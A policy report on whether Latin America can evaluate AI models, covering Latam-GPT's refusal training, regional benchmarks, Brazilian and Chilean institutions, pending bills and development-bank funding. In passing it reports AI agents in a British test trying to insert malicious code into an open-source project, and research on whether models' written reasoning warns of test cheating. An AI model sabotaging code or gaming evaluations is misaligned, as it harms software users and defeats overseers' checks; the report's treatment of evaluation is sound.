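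These tests would be useful because Latam-GPT may not have Llama's safeguards. Meta trains Llama to refuse harmful requests mostly in the Instruct version, but CENIA started from the base version, which has not had that training. How well Latam-GPT refuses therefore depends largely on CENIA's own fine-tuning. The model card lists better conversation and usefulness as the aims of that fine-tuning and does not mention refusals, though Latam-GPT may still refuse dangerous requests.

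According to its model card, Latam-GPT should not be used in health or education without additional controls. TeleSemana reports that CENIA and Microsoft plan case studies in both fields and in public services. Before a clinic or school relies on the model, someone could run the Portuguese half of MiJaBench and all of SESGO, about 22,000 prompts in total, on both Latam-GPT and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Latam-GPT needs around 140 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a university with a few large GPUs could do this. The comparison would show whether the regional model is more or less safe than the related American model on these tests.

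### Buenos Aires has safety researchers but no laboratory

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is probably the region's largest community working on the safety of advanced AI. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded it, and it has a couple of hundred members, many connected to the University of Buenos Aires. It runs courses and weekly workshops in which members reproduce experiments from recent safety papers, and it offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend.

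Some of its members' work deals directly with evaluation. They have studied whether a model's written reasoning gives reliable warning of what it is about to do, which matters for catching models that cheat on tests. They have also worked on combining the verdicts of several AI judges. MiJaBench gives each of its three judges one vote, and the majority was no more accurate overall than the best single judge, so a better way of weighing their verdicts could help. Another project is a toolkit to make tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks more robust. It seems to be the closest anyone in the region has come to working on dangerous-capability evaluation.

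Members produced much of this work at hackathons, where small teams build something in a few days. Hackathons are good for trying out ideas, but a usable test needs months of checking.

No Latin American university appears to have a permanent laboratory for this kind of safety research, with its own academic posts and computing power. People who want a career in it often go abroad. Two other training programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. A regional testing body could hire some of the people these programmes trained, but it would have to offer long-term jobs.

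### Could this material become a regional test suite?

A regional group could start with tests that already exist, but all of them would need more work.

| Test | Language | What it measures | What a regional suite would need to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiJaBench | Portuguese, English | Refusal of hateful requests | Spanish prompts and harmless controls |
| SESGO | Spanish | Stereotypes in multiple-choice answers | A Portuguese version and free-text answers |
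| La Leaderboard | Spanish and three other languages of Spain | Mostly language and reasoning | More Latin American material and closed models |
| Brazilian exams | Portuguese | Knowledge of school and professional subjects | Each year's new questions |
| CHOCLO and Trueque | Spanish | Knowledge of Latin American culture | Human checks on the scoring |

Spanish is the most obvious gap in safety testing, because it has no test as large as MiJaBench. Building one that covers nine groups would require about 18,000 hateful statements written in Spanish. SESGO has already identified 35 recurring claims about migrants in social media posts from the region, and these could supply themes for one group. The human checking is manageable, since the Goiás team's experts labelled 864 Portuguese responses, which would take about 43 hours at three minutes each. National differences might be the hardest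 part, because an insult familiar throughout Colombia may mean nothing in Argentina.

Tests in Indigenous languages are much less developed. La Leaderboard has received datasets in languages including Quechua, Guaraní, Aymara and Náhuatl, but had not yet used them to score models when Grandury and colleagues described it. Researchers also hold regular competitions on translating Indigenous languages, and IDB Lab has published *The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages*. None of this shows whether a model's safeguards work in Quechua. None of the tests in the table covers Haitian Creole, even though mistakes in it can be serious. ChatGPT once translated "asylum" into Creole as a made-up word, according to Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*.

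Training-data contamination is a harder problem for MiJaBench than for an ordinary quiz, because MiJaBench publishes its prompts and the models' responses partly so that developers can train safer models on them. A regional group could write a second set of prompts in the same way and keep it private. TELEIA, one of La Leaderboard's Spanish tests, did something similar by publishing an adapted version and holding back the original.

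Licences look like a smaller obstacle. La Leaderboard's permissive licence lets others copy and change it, and SESGO's data and code are public. MiJaBench prohibits its use to train malicious systems, which would not affect testers. Anyone who modifies or redistributes Latam-GPT must follow Meta's licence for Llama 3.1. But a combined suite would include material from many sources. Grandury and colleagues warn that other organisations may have collected some of La Leaderboard's data unethically or even illegally, so a government would want to check each dataset before endorsing the suite.

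Upkeep is probably the biggest weakness of these tests. MiJaBench and SESGO relied on research grants, and María Grandury coordinated La Leaderboard as a volunteer for its first six months. The published results for MiJaBench and SESGO cover models from 2025 or earlier, which the models' developers have since replaced. Rerunning the tests on current models would be fairly cheap, but researchers get little credit for repeating an old experiment, and nobody is required to do it. One full contribution to the Ibero-American AI Alliance would be enough to pay a small team to do it.

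Even a well-kept suite of this kind would say very little about dangerous capabilities.

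## Does any Latin American government have a body that could run evaluations?

No Latin American government had an operating AI safety institute in June 2026, and there is no obvious sign that one has opened since. Brazil comes closest, with a proposal for an institute, a budget for a transparency centre that does not seem to have opened, a measurement agency that researches AI, and a data protection agency that supervises companies while they test their own products. Peru has binding AI rules and Chile has a capable research centre, but neither country seems to have a public body that tests models.

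### Why a regional group needs national bodies

A regional group could write questions and run them on open-weight models without any government's permission, but it would need governments to act on what it found. Suppose five testers working for ten countries discover that a popular chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which can make bleeding worse, to people who ask in Portuguese about treating dengue. The testers can publish the result and write to the developer, but only a Brazilian authority can order the developer to fix the chatbot in Brazil. If the developer disputes the finding, that authority will need someone who can read the logs and repeat the test.

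A regional group would also get its permanent staff from national bodies, since a ministry can lend only testers it employs. Foreign governments need a body to work with too, and a loose group of universities would be an awkward partner for the International Network.

A power to test AI systems is more useful to an authority than a power to demand documents, but either can go unused for years if nobody on its staff knows how to design an evaluation.

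### The proposal for a Brazilian institute

In a 2025 report, the technology institute ITS Rio and CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank on international relations, proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil. ITS Rio wrote the report with CEBRI's support, and Microsoft paid for part of it.

The institute would research how to make AI systems safer and use them better, publish guidelines and protocols that others could adopt, and connect Brazilian organisations with each other and with institutes abroad. CEBRI lists safety tests of advanced models and joint testing exercises as examples of what existing institutes do, but does not commit the new one to running any. It also gives no budget or staff numbers. Under this plan, the institute could become a testing laboratory or mostly publish guidance.

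The Brazilian institute would advise regulators and companies but have no power over them. The British and American institutes are not regulators either. If a developer refused access, the Brazilian institute would have to persuade a regulator to step in.

The proposal differs from those models mainly by giving opportunities the same weight as safety. CEBRI argues that the first institutes focused on the risks of advanced AI and drew attention away from competitiveness, fairness and bias. It also worries that vague talk of security turns general debates about AI into national security matters and crowds out questions more important for a developing country.

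This argument has some merit. Brazil has good reason to ask which models work best in its hospitals, and testing this takes much the same staff and tools as testing safety. But an institute with a mission to promote AI might hesitate to publish bad results. The argument about security is also weaker than when CEBRI made it in early 2025. Since then, AI agents in a British test have tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and Brazilian companies also use open-source software.

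The other departure is in governance, because CEBRI thinks an institute run by a single actor can quickly lose its independence when politics changes. When CEBRI wrote this, the American institute was under review after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI risks, and Britain had just replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name.

CEBRI offers two designs. One is an independent centre governed by experts from several sectors, somewhat like Brazil's Internet Steering Committee. The centre would be harder to capture but slower, and officials would find it difficult to take part formally. The other is a government body that works closely with outsiders. It would have trouble raising money from anyone but the state.

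The government body is probably better for testing models. Other governments are more likely to share sensitive results with it, and it could more easily work alongside a regulator. A board drawn from several sectors would probably include AI companies, which would then help govern the body that tests their products. Such a board protects against control by one company but does not remove that conflict of interest.

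CEBRI's plan to reuse existing methods is easier to support because developing new tests is expensive. The institute could start with free tools, such as Britain's Inspect and the region's own benchmarks, and spend its money on adapting them.

In March 2025 the proposal's backers discussed it with more than 25 Brazilian participants, about two-thirds of them from government bodies. Participants' suggestions included linking the institute to a government body while keeping its funding flexible, and building on an existing organisation. They also suggested limiting its work to safety and "red lines" (uses of AI that international texts rule out, such as mass surveillance), which is a narrower job than its proposed name describes.

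The institute is still a proposal. Brazil also reportedly announced its own institute, focused on environmental uses of AI, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but there has been no clear sign of it since.

### A planned centre and a working measurement agency

The Brazilian AI Plan, the government's strategy for 2024 to 2028, includes a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI, with a budget of 40 million reais. The centre is supposed to help people explain, audit and supervise AI systems used in the country.

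At about 5.4 reais to the dollar, Brazil's total budget is roughly US$7.4 million. Singapore's institute receives about US$7.5 million every year, according to figures that CEBRI reproduces. Spread over five years, the Brazilian budget would still be enough for a useful team. If a specialist cost 400,000 reais a year, twelve would cost 4.8 million, leaving 3.2 million a year for computing and for paying people to write questions.

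The name resembles that of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the European Commission set up in April 2023. Its specialists inspect and test the algorithms of large online platforms, and the Commission uses their findings to enforce the law. A Brazilian centre could work with a regulator in the same way, avoiding the main weakness of a purely advisory institute. But in 2025 CEBRI still described the centre as a future project, and there is no obvious sign that it has since hired staff or tested anything.

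Inmetro, Brazil's national institute of metrology, quality and technology, has relevant experience. Under a 1999 law it can write technical regulations and check whether products comply with them. Its network of inspectors takes samples of products already on sale and sends them to accredited laboratories. If a product fails, the inspectors open proceedings against the company. CEBRI reports that Inmetro also researches the safety and reliability of AI and recently set up its own AI centre.

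The same routine could work for a chatbot. An inspector could open an ordinary account, send the chatbot 300 questions and pass the answers to a laboratory for marking, without asking the developer for anything. Inmetro would have to repeat the tests often, because a developer can change a chatbot overnight, whereas a toaster stays the same after it passes. It would also need a regulation that defined a passing score, and it is unclear whether its current powers cover general-purpose chatbots.

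Other countries involve their measurement agencies in this work. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and France's INESIA includes the national metrology laboratory. Some participants in CEBRI's consultation wanted to use Inmetro as a base for the new institute. That seems better than starting from nothing, although Inmetro has no known record of evaluating leading AI models.

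### The two Brazilian bills

Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338, would create a national system for regulating AI, with an authority that could audit AI systems and punish companies that break the rules, but it would not create an AI safety institute. Unlike the region's other AI bills, it uses some of the vocabulary of advanced AI risk, with provisions on general-purpose models and systemic risk. It also covers many matters that have little to do with testing, such as payments to copyright holders.

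The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where it remains. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had agreed a timetable with the deputy in charge of the bill, ending in a vote on 27 May 2026. No vote took place that day. In June, Motta said that deputies were still working on the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

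By July, Congress had postponed the vote on the bill until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). If deputies change it substantially, the Senate will have to vote again.

The government sent Congress a companion bill, PL 6237, on 8 December 2025 because, under Brazilian law, only the executive can propose certain changes to the structure of the administration, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains. Congress is supposed to combine the two texts. PL 6237 would put the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) in charge of coordinating AI regulation and of any sector without its own regulator. Health, telecommunications and other regulators would supervise AI in their own fields.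 A council of ministers and ANPD's head would set the overall policy, with advice from a committee of scientists and another of companies and civil society.

Marques Junior (2025), of the lawyers' institute IAB, reproduces the text of PL 6237, which includes several powers that would matter to evaluators:

| Article | What authorities could do | How close it comes to testing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Support infrastructure for evaluating the safety of AI models and applications | Could pay for testing, but only says that they "may" do it |
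| 5 | Let accredited institutions have access to data for audits and research | Could bring in universities |
| 8 | Audit high-risk applications, or order someone else to audit them | Could include tests |
| 8 | Order an assessment of an application's impact | Produces a document |
| 10 | Investigate models and applications jointly when they have good reason to suspect a violation | Could include tests |
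| 11 | Let the competition authority order access to training and test data for high-risk AI | Only for competition cases |

Article 3 has attracted interest because it explicitly mentions safety evaluation. Safety evaluation is one of ten things the article says the government may encourage, alongside cloud computing and the local production of components. The article provides no funding and names no responsible body. A minister could cite it to support building a testing laboratory, but it does not require one.

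The audit power in Article 8 is stronger. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. ANPD or the banking regulator could send the system 2,000 invented applications, changing only the applicant's neighbourhood, and count how often the decision changed. That would be a real evaluation. But Article 8 would also allow the regulator to hire auditors who only checked that the bank had filled in its paperwork.

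The power also applies to applications that are high-risk or have important legal effects. A general-purpose model that can write malware may not count as either until someone builds it into a product. The authorities could label such a model "materially relevant" and could investigate if they suspected that it broke the law. But the bill does not clearly let them routinely test every powerful new model, which is probably its biggest gap for dangerous-capability evaluations.

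Brazil's 2018 data protection law already lets ANPD audit automated decisions for discrimination when a company cites commercial secrecy in refusing to explain them. A small team could use this power to build experience without waiting for Congress, though only with systems that process personal data.

### Testing under ANPD's supervision

ANPD has also set up a regulatory sandbox for AI products. It chose three companies, and the first cycle began on 18 March 2026. According to TozziniFreire, the projects are Metatext's platform for making autonomous AI agents more secure, Synapse AI's system for managing railways in real time, and Prevvine's medical assistant based on adapted language models.

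This is the closest any of the region's regulators in these sources has come to testing AI. Prevvine uses a tool called HarpIA for assessments involving medical professionals. These assessments could produce useful scores if the doctors mark enough answers and mark them consistently. Metatext works on agent security, which the International Network's guide to automated testing does not cover. The University of São Paulo's centre for AI and machine learning is also involved, so ANPD can consult technical specialists without employing them all.

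But the companies in the sandbox volunteered and are testing their own products, and none of them built the general-purpose models that most Brazilians use. The first cycle was mostly spent preparing the testing environments and identifying problems, such as poor communication between the companies and the university. Later cycles were to cover security, transparency and data governance, and the sandbox is due to end this month. Brazil will mainly have a set of reports unless ANPD keeps the people and methods together afterwards, which could be the start of an evaluation team.

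Other Brazilian regulators are creating demand for such a team. Since August 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine's rules have required medical institutions that develop or buy AI to have internal procedures for checking its safety and quality. The telecommunications regulator requires the AI that operators use to be reliable and non-discriminatory. Hospitals and phone companies will struggle to meet these requirements without testing, and few will want to develop the tests alone.

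### Chile has the researchers, and Peru has the rules

CENIA, which coordinates Latam-GPT, has the strongest technical team of the Chilean organisations in this field. Its researchers know how to train and run a large model, and its project produced CHOCLO, the large test of Latin American culture. With some training, they could probably run most of the tests in the International Network's guide. But CENIA is a research centre and has no authority over AI companies. It can test open-weight models and public chatbots, as anyone can, but cannot demand a developer's records or order a correction. It would also have a conflict of interest when evaluating Latam-GPT or its competitors.

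Chile's AI bill, which the government introduced in 2024, could supply the missing authority. Like PL 2338, it follows the EU's AI Act by sorting uses of AI according to risk. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate, but it had not become law by mid-2026, and there is no obvious sign that it has since. The 2024 draft would make the country's new data protection agency responsible for supervision. The agency would probably have to hire or borrow testers, most obviously from CENIA. The bill does not create an AI safety institute.

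Peru's Congress passed an AI law, Law 31814, in 2023, and the government's 2025 regulation gave the region its first binding general rules on AI. The law requires the government's digital secretariat to direct, evaluate and supervise the use of AI. As in the Santiago Declaration, it is unclear whether "evaluate" means anyone has to run a model.

The regulation bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. For high-risk uses, it relies mostly on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight, so the secretariat could examine documents such as a company's explanation of how its system works. It is much less clear whether the secretariat could demand access to the system itself and run its own questions, and there is no known record of it doing so. A Peruvian official checking a lender's system for bias might have to start with the lender's own account of it.

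Neighbouring countries are less equipped to run evaluations. Bills in Mexico and Colombia follow the same European pattern, and neither would create a testing institute. Uruguay's electronic government agency, Agesic, has technical staff and helped organise the Montevideo summit. It could plausibly host two or three evaluators to check AI tools before public agencies buy them, but it is not known to have tested any models.

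### Powers and practice compared

The table separates what each body may do from what it has done.

| Body | Can it demand documents? | Can it insist on testing? | Has it tested AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANPD, Brazil | Yes, on personal data; the bills would add more | Limited audits now; audits of high-risk applications under PL 6237 | It supervises companies' own tests |
| Inmetro, Brazil | Within its product rules | Yes for regulated products; unclear for AI | No known evaluation of a leading model |
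| CENIA, Chile | No | No | Its project wrote a large cultural test |
| Digital secretariat, Peru | Probably, for high-risk uses | Unclear | None known |

Brazil could fill most of the gaps in its row without a new institute. ANPD has some legal powers, Inmetro knows how to run a testing system, and the researchers at the Federal University of Goiás who built MiJaBench know how to test language models. If the three agreed to work together, with funding from the transparency centre's 40 million reais, they could produce their first results within a year. The agencies would have to settle who is in charge, which may be harder than the technical work.

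A Brazilian team could also help neighbouring countries. PL 6237 would let Brazilian regulators cooperate with foreign authorities, under the Foreign Ministry's coordination, so they might be able to share methods and results without waiting for a treaty. They could not share their legal powers, though, so if the team found a dangerous fault in a chatbot that Peruvians also use, Peru's secretariat would still have to act under Peruvian law.

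## What have development banks paid for?

Development banks are an obvious source of money for a Latin American testing team. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) has run a programme on responsible AI since 2019, and CAF, which co-sponsors the ministerial summits, helped pay for Latam-GPT. So far, both banks have mostly financed advice, training and the use of AI. The closest either seems to have come to funding regular evaluations is an IDB project that aims to carry out 400 certifications or tests with small companies by about late 2027.

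### How a bank could pay for testing

A development bank belongs to a group of governments and lends to them, usually on better terms than commercial banks offer. A government could borrow to set up a testing unit inside a regulator and spend the loan on computers and salaries. The unit would continue after the loan ran out only if the government then paid the staff from its ordinary budget. Development bank loans are large enough to fund such a unit. The IDB approved US$24.4 million in 2024 for Uruguay's digital transformation, according to its *Apoyo al Avance de la IA en América Latina y el Caribe* (2025), and one per cent of that would pay about three evaluators for a year.

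Banks also give grants, which they call technical cooperation, to pay consultants or a partner organisation to do a defined job. These grants are much smaller than loans. For most types of CAF grant that closed in 2023, the average was between US$140,000 and US$250,000 (CAF, 2024). That would be enough to write a benchmark and run it a few times, but the testers would have to find other work when the grant ended.

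A bank can also use its own money to produce a regional public good, something every country in the region can use, such as a set of test questions in Spanish. Twenty governments would then not have to agree on how to split the cost. The bank could renew the funding every year, but a new bank president with different priorities could end it.

Finally, a bank can attach conditions to the projects it finances. For example, if a health ministry spent part of a US$20 million loan on a diagnostic chatbot, the bank could withhold the last payment until independent testers had run the chatbot on local cases and published its accuracy. The ministry's contract could require the supplier to give the testers access. Conditions could therefore give testers access and a limited mandate, which a grant for salaries cannot, but only for products the bank helps pay for.

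Conditions could also support a permanent team. If each test cost US$50,000 and the bank financed 20 such products a year, the testers would earn US$1 million annually for as long as the bank kept financing AI. The bank would still need to pay for a small core staff, because no project would commission tests of a new model before anyone had bought it.

The IDB already has some of what it would need for this. An annex to its *Artificial Intelligence Framework for the Inter-American Development Bank Group* classifies AI risks, which could help staff decide which projects need a test. The bank also routinely attaches conditions to its grants, although those in its AI projects tend to be administrative. One partner, for example, had to submit a procurement plan and appoint a manager and a coordinator before it could receive its first payment.

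### What fAIr LAC has produced

The IDB and its innovation laboratory, IDB Lab, launched fAIr LAC in 2019 to promote ethical and responsible AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. The initiative follows the OECD's AI principles and has run pilot projects in Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, according to *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean* by Carrasco, Narita and colleagues. Related university projects included one by Chile's Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez on how governments buy algorithms and one by the Tecnológico de Monterrey on social services in the Mexican state of Jalisco.

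Most of the government results that Carrasco and colleagues report are policies. In Uruguay, the IDB supported an AI strategy for digital government, including a public consultation on the text. In Colombia, it helped develop an ethical framework and a national policy on digital transformation and AI. Neither country gained a testing team from these policies, but they may well have improved how officials think about AI, and the Colombian framework could give auditors a standard to apply.

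Carrasco and colleagues also conclude from the pilots that a project is more likely to go ahead when an organisation's leaders and technical staff are both committed to it, and that ethical concerns need continual review as part of ordinary project management. The advice also suits a future testing programme. Evaluators who find a fault in a ministry's chatbot will achieve little if the minister approved the test but the technicians who run the chatbot never agreed to it.

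In April 2023, the IDB approved a modest follow-up grant of US$150,000 for pilots, according to its *Design and Execution of Pilot Projects under fAIr LAC Initiative* (2023). The grant, which has since closed, was meant to teach officials and entrepreneurs more about using AI in social services. In November 2023, the IDB and IDB Lab launched a new phase, fAIr LAC+, to give countries a single place to find consulting, training and tools, according to Jamaica Observer's *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC* (2023). The initiative was still active in 2025.

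Its tools come in a package called fAIr LAC in a Box, which includes ethical self-assessments for public agencies and for entrepreneurs, separate handbooks for project directors and data scientists, and a guide to auditing algorithms. The data science handbook, the most technical of these, advises teams that build models on how to avoid unexpected results, so it could improve their own testing.

### The self-assessment step by step

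IDB Lab began developing the self-assessment for entrepreneurs in 2020 around three subjects: the solution, the system and society. It published the guide in May 2021 as fAIr LAC's first product for entrepreneurs, to help them prevent errors, bias, discrimination and exclusion, according to IDB's *Ethical Assessment of AI for Actors within the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem* (2021). Companies can also take the assessment as part of a longer programme with mentors. The table follows the steps in IDB's *El camino hacia la excelencia con fAIr LAC*.

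| Step | What the company does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | Agrees on the scope and signs a participation agreement, including a non-disclosure agreement | A defined scope for the assessment |
| Self-assessment | Answers questions about its AI product | A diagnosis with recommendations |
| Validation | Gives feedback on the process | An IDB Lab review of the process, with indicators for the next stage |
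| Training | Works on the recommendations | An improved product and a fAIr LAC diploma |

None of these steps requires running the product on test cases. Suppose a start-up sells software that ranks job applicants. Its founders might report that most of the CVs in their training data came from men, and the diagnosis might recommend adding more women's CVs. That advice is useful, and some founders may never have thought about the problem, but the diagnosis can only reflect what they know and choose to report.

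To test whether the software favours one gender, which even its founders may not know, someone could take 500 CVs, make two copies of each that differ only in having a man's or a woman's first name, and count how often the software ranks the man's copy higher. If gender had no effect, the count would be about 250, and normally between 228 and 272. A count of 290 would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

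The non-disclosure agreement probably makes companies more willing to admit problems, but it also makes it harder for a regulator or customer to learn from the diagnosis. Companies can show the diploma more easily, and the IDB encourages them to add a slide on ethical AI to their presentations. An investor who sees the slide could easily assume that someone has tested the product.

The audit guide comes closer to evaluation. According to IDB, its structured questions help an organisation decide whether an AI system needs an audit and what the audit should cover. Aránguiz Villagrán argues in *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* that audits inform regulators and the people a system affects, as well as the organisation that uses it. Even with the guide, an organisation without skilled auditors would have to hire some.

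IDB (2022) lists among its resources the final report of an algorithmic audit of a system called Laura. Auditors often run a system on test cases, so this audit may have included a model evaluation. It is a useful example for others to follow, but a single audit requires neither permanent staff nor a recurring budget.

IDB Lab has also supported testing software. A 2022 call for projects on gender and AI led to QuantilAI: Algorithmic Audit, a project meant to automate bias evaluations of algorithms. The Colombian company Quantil, apparently the firm behind it, later helped write SESGO, the Spanish-language benchmark on stereotypes. It is unclear whether any IDB money went into SESGO, but the case suggests that a small innovation grant can reach people who later build useful tests, even when the bank has no evaluation programme of its own.

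### The project that plans 400 certifications or tests

RAI 4 Growth (Responsible AI for Growth) is the largest of the IDB AI grant projects covered here that have a published budget. IDB Lab is providing US$1.7 million and partners another US$1.5 million. Adigital, Spain's association for the digital economy, runs most of the project. According to its public record, IDB's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2024), the bank approved the project in September 2024 and work is under way. It starts with Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay.

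The project mainly aims to make small companies more competitive by helping them use AI responsibly. About US$1.67 million, just over half the budget, is for tools, services and certifications. Carrasco and colleagues describe three kinds of tool the project may use: self-assessments like fAIr LAC's, assessments of social impact, and audits and bias tests. The audits and bias tests are meant to measure a system's performance and fairness and find unwanted behaviour, so they could be real evaluations. The planned certificates include one on gender bias and one on carbon footprint, both based on Adigital's existing certificate for algorithmic transparency.

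The target of 400 combines certifications and tests, so it is hard to say how many will involve running a system. A company might earn a transparency certificate by producing good documents. The US$1.67 million comes to about US$4,200 for each of the 400, and it also has to pay for a website, guides and plans for measuring results, so most of the checks will have to be fairly light. The test with 500 pairs of CVs could be done for US$4,200 if the company gave the testers access to its software.

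These tests would cover the companies' own products rather than the leading general-purpose models. But Carrasco and colleagues point out that most companies that use AI build on models that others have trained. If ten start-ups in different countries used the same model and all their products showed the same bias, testers would have good reason to examine that model. They could notice the pattern only if the project recorded which model each company used and compared the results.

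Some of the project's other targets are weak measures of success. One is for 350,000 women to use or benefit from products whose makers have taken steps against gender bias. A lender could meet that target and still turn down too many women. In the third year, Adigital is to carry out a better check by evaluating whether the ethical criteria reduced bias and discrimination in selected pilots. If it publishes error rates from before and after the criteria were applied, they could be among the most useful AI test results in the region.

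To sustain RAI 4 Growth after the grant ends, Adigital intends to develop a business model that combines free and paid services. Fees could keep testers employed without another grant, but they would mostly fund tests that companies want. A start-up might pay for a certificate that helps it sell in Europe, but nobody would pay for a test of how a free foreign chatbot answers questions in Guaraní. If Adigital, an association of digital companies, depended on certification fees, it would also have a reason to avoid denying certificates to its customers.

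### A regional grant without evaluators

The IDB's newest broad grant for AI policy went to all 26 of its borrowing member countries. IDB's *Supporting the Advancement of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) records that the bank approved US$650,000 in July 2025 and that work is continuing. Over three years, that is about US$217,000 a year, or just over US$8,000 a year per country.

Its largest component, worth US$300,000, pays for policymakers to exchange experience and receive training. The bank expects to hold two high-level dialogues and train 52 people, two from each country. Another US$200,000 funds AI pilots in public administration and a searchable platform on the IDB's AI projects, with a conversational assistant to help staff find lessons from earlier work. The remaining US$150,000 is for AI policies and strategies and for a method of measuring how much computing power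 countries lack. The expected outputs do not include model testing.

The grant's rationale would support a benchmark, though. IDB staff noted that countries find it hard to choose among the many language models, which differ in ability and cost. They cited a commercial comparison of 30 leading models, which could help a ministry narrow its choice but would be a poor guide to how well each model explains Paraguayan tax law. A fraction of the US$200,000 component would pay for a shared set of local questions.

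The three planned pilots will use AI in areas such as justice, public safety, health and employment, where mistakes can do serious harm. Countries will receive support in the order they apply until the money runs out, and each must first send a letter of no objection. The IDB could also ask for a short test plan. For example, an employment agency piloting a job-matching program could compare the program's matches with those of experienced advisers before anyone relied on it.

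### CAF's larger budget

There is no public figure for CAF's spending on the ministerial process. Euronews (2026) reports that Latam-GPT cost US$550,000 to develop and that CAF provided most of the money. SpaceDaily names CENIA's own resources as the other main source but does not give the split.

Five per cent of that, US$27,500, could have paid for safety testing, including a run of the existing Portuguese and Spanish tests and many hours of human checking. CAF could also have asked CENIA to publish the results before releasing the model. CENIA released the weights without any test results, so if CAF did set such a condition, it had no visible effect. A condition like this would be easy to add to the funding for the next version.

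CAF's wider digital budget is much larger. In September 2026 it said it would double its financing for projects with significant digital components to more than US$12 billion over five years, according to News Millenium's *CAF convoca a América Latina y el Caribe a definir su papel* (2026). The money is for helping governments use AI safely and effectively, building infrastructure such as data centres and cybersecurity, and helping businesses adopt the technology. Testing would fit well under the first of these, but CAF has not announced any.

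The US$12 billion should not be read as an AI budget, because a loan for a hospital might count if the hospital includes a digital records system. CAF earlier reported a total of US$2.785 billion over six years for internet access, digital inclusion and the digitalisation of companies and governments. Doubling to US$12 billion implies that CAF was already spending about US$6 billion over five years, so the new figure is probably based on a broader definition or follows a large rise in spending.

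Either way, CAF could afford an evaluation team. The five-person team imagined for the Ibero-American AI Alliance would cost 500,000 euros a year, less than 0.03% of the yearly amount if US$12 billion is spread over five years. CAF would probably have to pay for the team from grants rather than loans, but its grants are large enough too. CAF (2025) reports that its own technical cooperation fund provided US$21.2 million, or 60%, of the money for grants that closed in 2024, so the total was about US$35 million. The team would take less than 2% of a similar sum each year.

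So far CAF's AI programme has focused more on computing and policy. In 2023 it agreed with the Multilateral Cooperation Center for Development Finance to fund studies for a network of AI computing centres, starting with Chile and the Dominican Republic (CAF, 2023). This is one of at least four efforts to study much the same problem, along with the Montevideo Roadmap's computing study, ECLAC's study and the IDB's new method for measuring shortages. One of the sponsors could probably have paid for a shared GPU server instead and learned a good deal from seeing who used it.

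In the Caribbean, CAF launched a roadmap for national AI programmes that includes responsible governance as one of its five pillars, according to the University of the West Indies (UWI). CAF's AI coordinator, Enrique Zapata, said at the launch that the bank was working with countries to finance data centres with GPUs. CAF and the UN Development Programme have also brought together governments, parliaments, companies, academics and civil society groups to agree on regional priorities, according to UNDP (2026). These discussions could help a testing programme find supporters, but CAF would still have to decide to pay for it.

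### Do the banks prefer adoption to scrutiny?

The best argument for working through the banks is that they reach many ministries and outlast governments, and the project records partly support it. The IDB's 2025 grant covers more countries than signed the Santiago Declaration, and the bank plans to have a permanent contact in each agency that handles AI policy. fAIr LAC has also continued through changes of president in all four countries where it ran its first pilots.

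But a bank's individual projects are short. RAI 4 Growth and the 2025 grant each last 36 months, which is shorter than a normal presidential term in most of the region. IDB staff also worry that turnover among senior officials could disrupt the 2025 grant, and plan to protect it by forming a technical team of country delegates. A testing team would benefit from the bank's long life only if the bank kept renewing the team's funding. Brookings raises the same concern about Latam-GPT, whose future depends on cooperation that can outlast political and funding cycles.

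Critics could reasonably object that development banks fund the adoption of AI more readily than its scrutiny. Several recent IDB grants support this objection. One will measure how widely companies use AI and whether it improves their performance (IDB 2024). Another will study AI adoption among small firms and help public institutions design policies for it (IDB, *Fostering AI adoption to Accelerate MSME Productivity in LAC*, 2026). A third will help regulators use AI to analyse the effects of new rules and the public's comments on them, but its stated objectives do not include checking whether the AI tools are accurate (IDB 2026).

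Some projects are exceptions. RAI 4 Growth plans bias tests, and the audit guide and QuantilAI are both about scrutinizing AI. A June 2026 grant is meant to give policymakers regular technical information about frontier AI (IDB, 2026). This could include evaluation results from the British institute or other testers, which would at least help ministries understand what the strongest models can do. Still, the banks usually respond to risk with guidance, training and certificates.

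The banks also have good reasons to promote adoption. The *Development in the Americas* report estimates that wide, high-impact use of AI could raise the region's GDP by 5.1% over a decade, according to Jornal de Brasília's *América Latina pode crescer 5,1% a mais em uma década* (2026). Losing that growth would harm a poor region. IDB Invest, the IDB Group's private investment arm, has warned that too many bureaucratic frameworks could delay development and leave the region behind. A testing requirement that delayed every small project by six months would deserve that criticism.

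However, the estimate assumes that AI works well enough to have a high impact. A clinic gains little from a diagnostic tool that misses cases of dengue, and a ministry that buys the wrong chatbot may have to pay for a replacement. Carrasco and colleagues argue similarly for RAI 4 Growth, describing a lack of trust as a barrier to adoption. Testing can therefore serve the banks' main purpose, as long as they match the test to the risk. A chatbot that gives a library's opening hours might need an afternoon of checks, while software that decides who receives a disability pension should probably have an independent evaluation.

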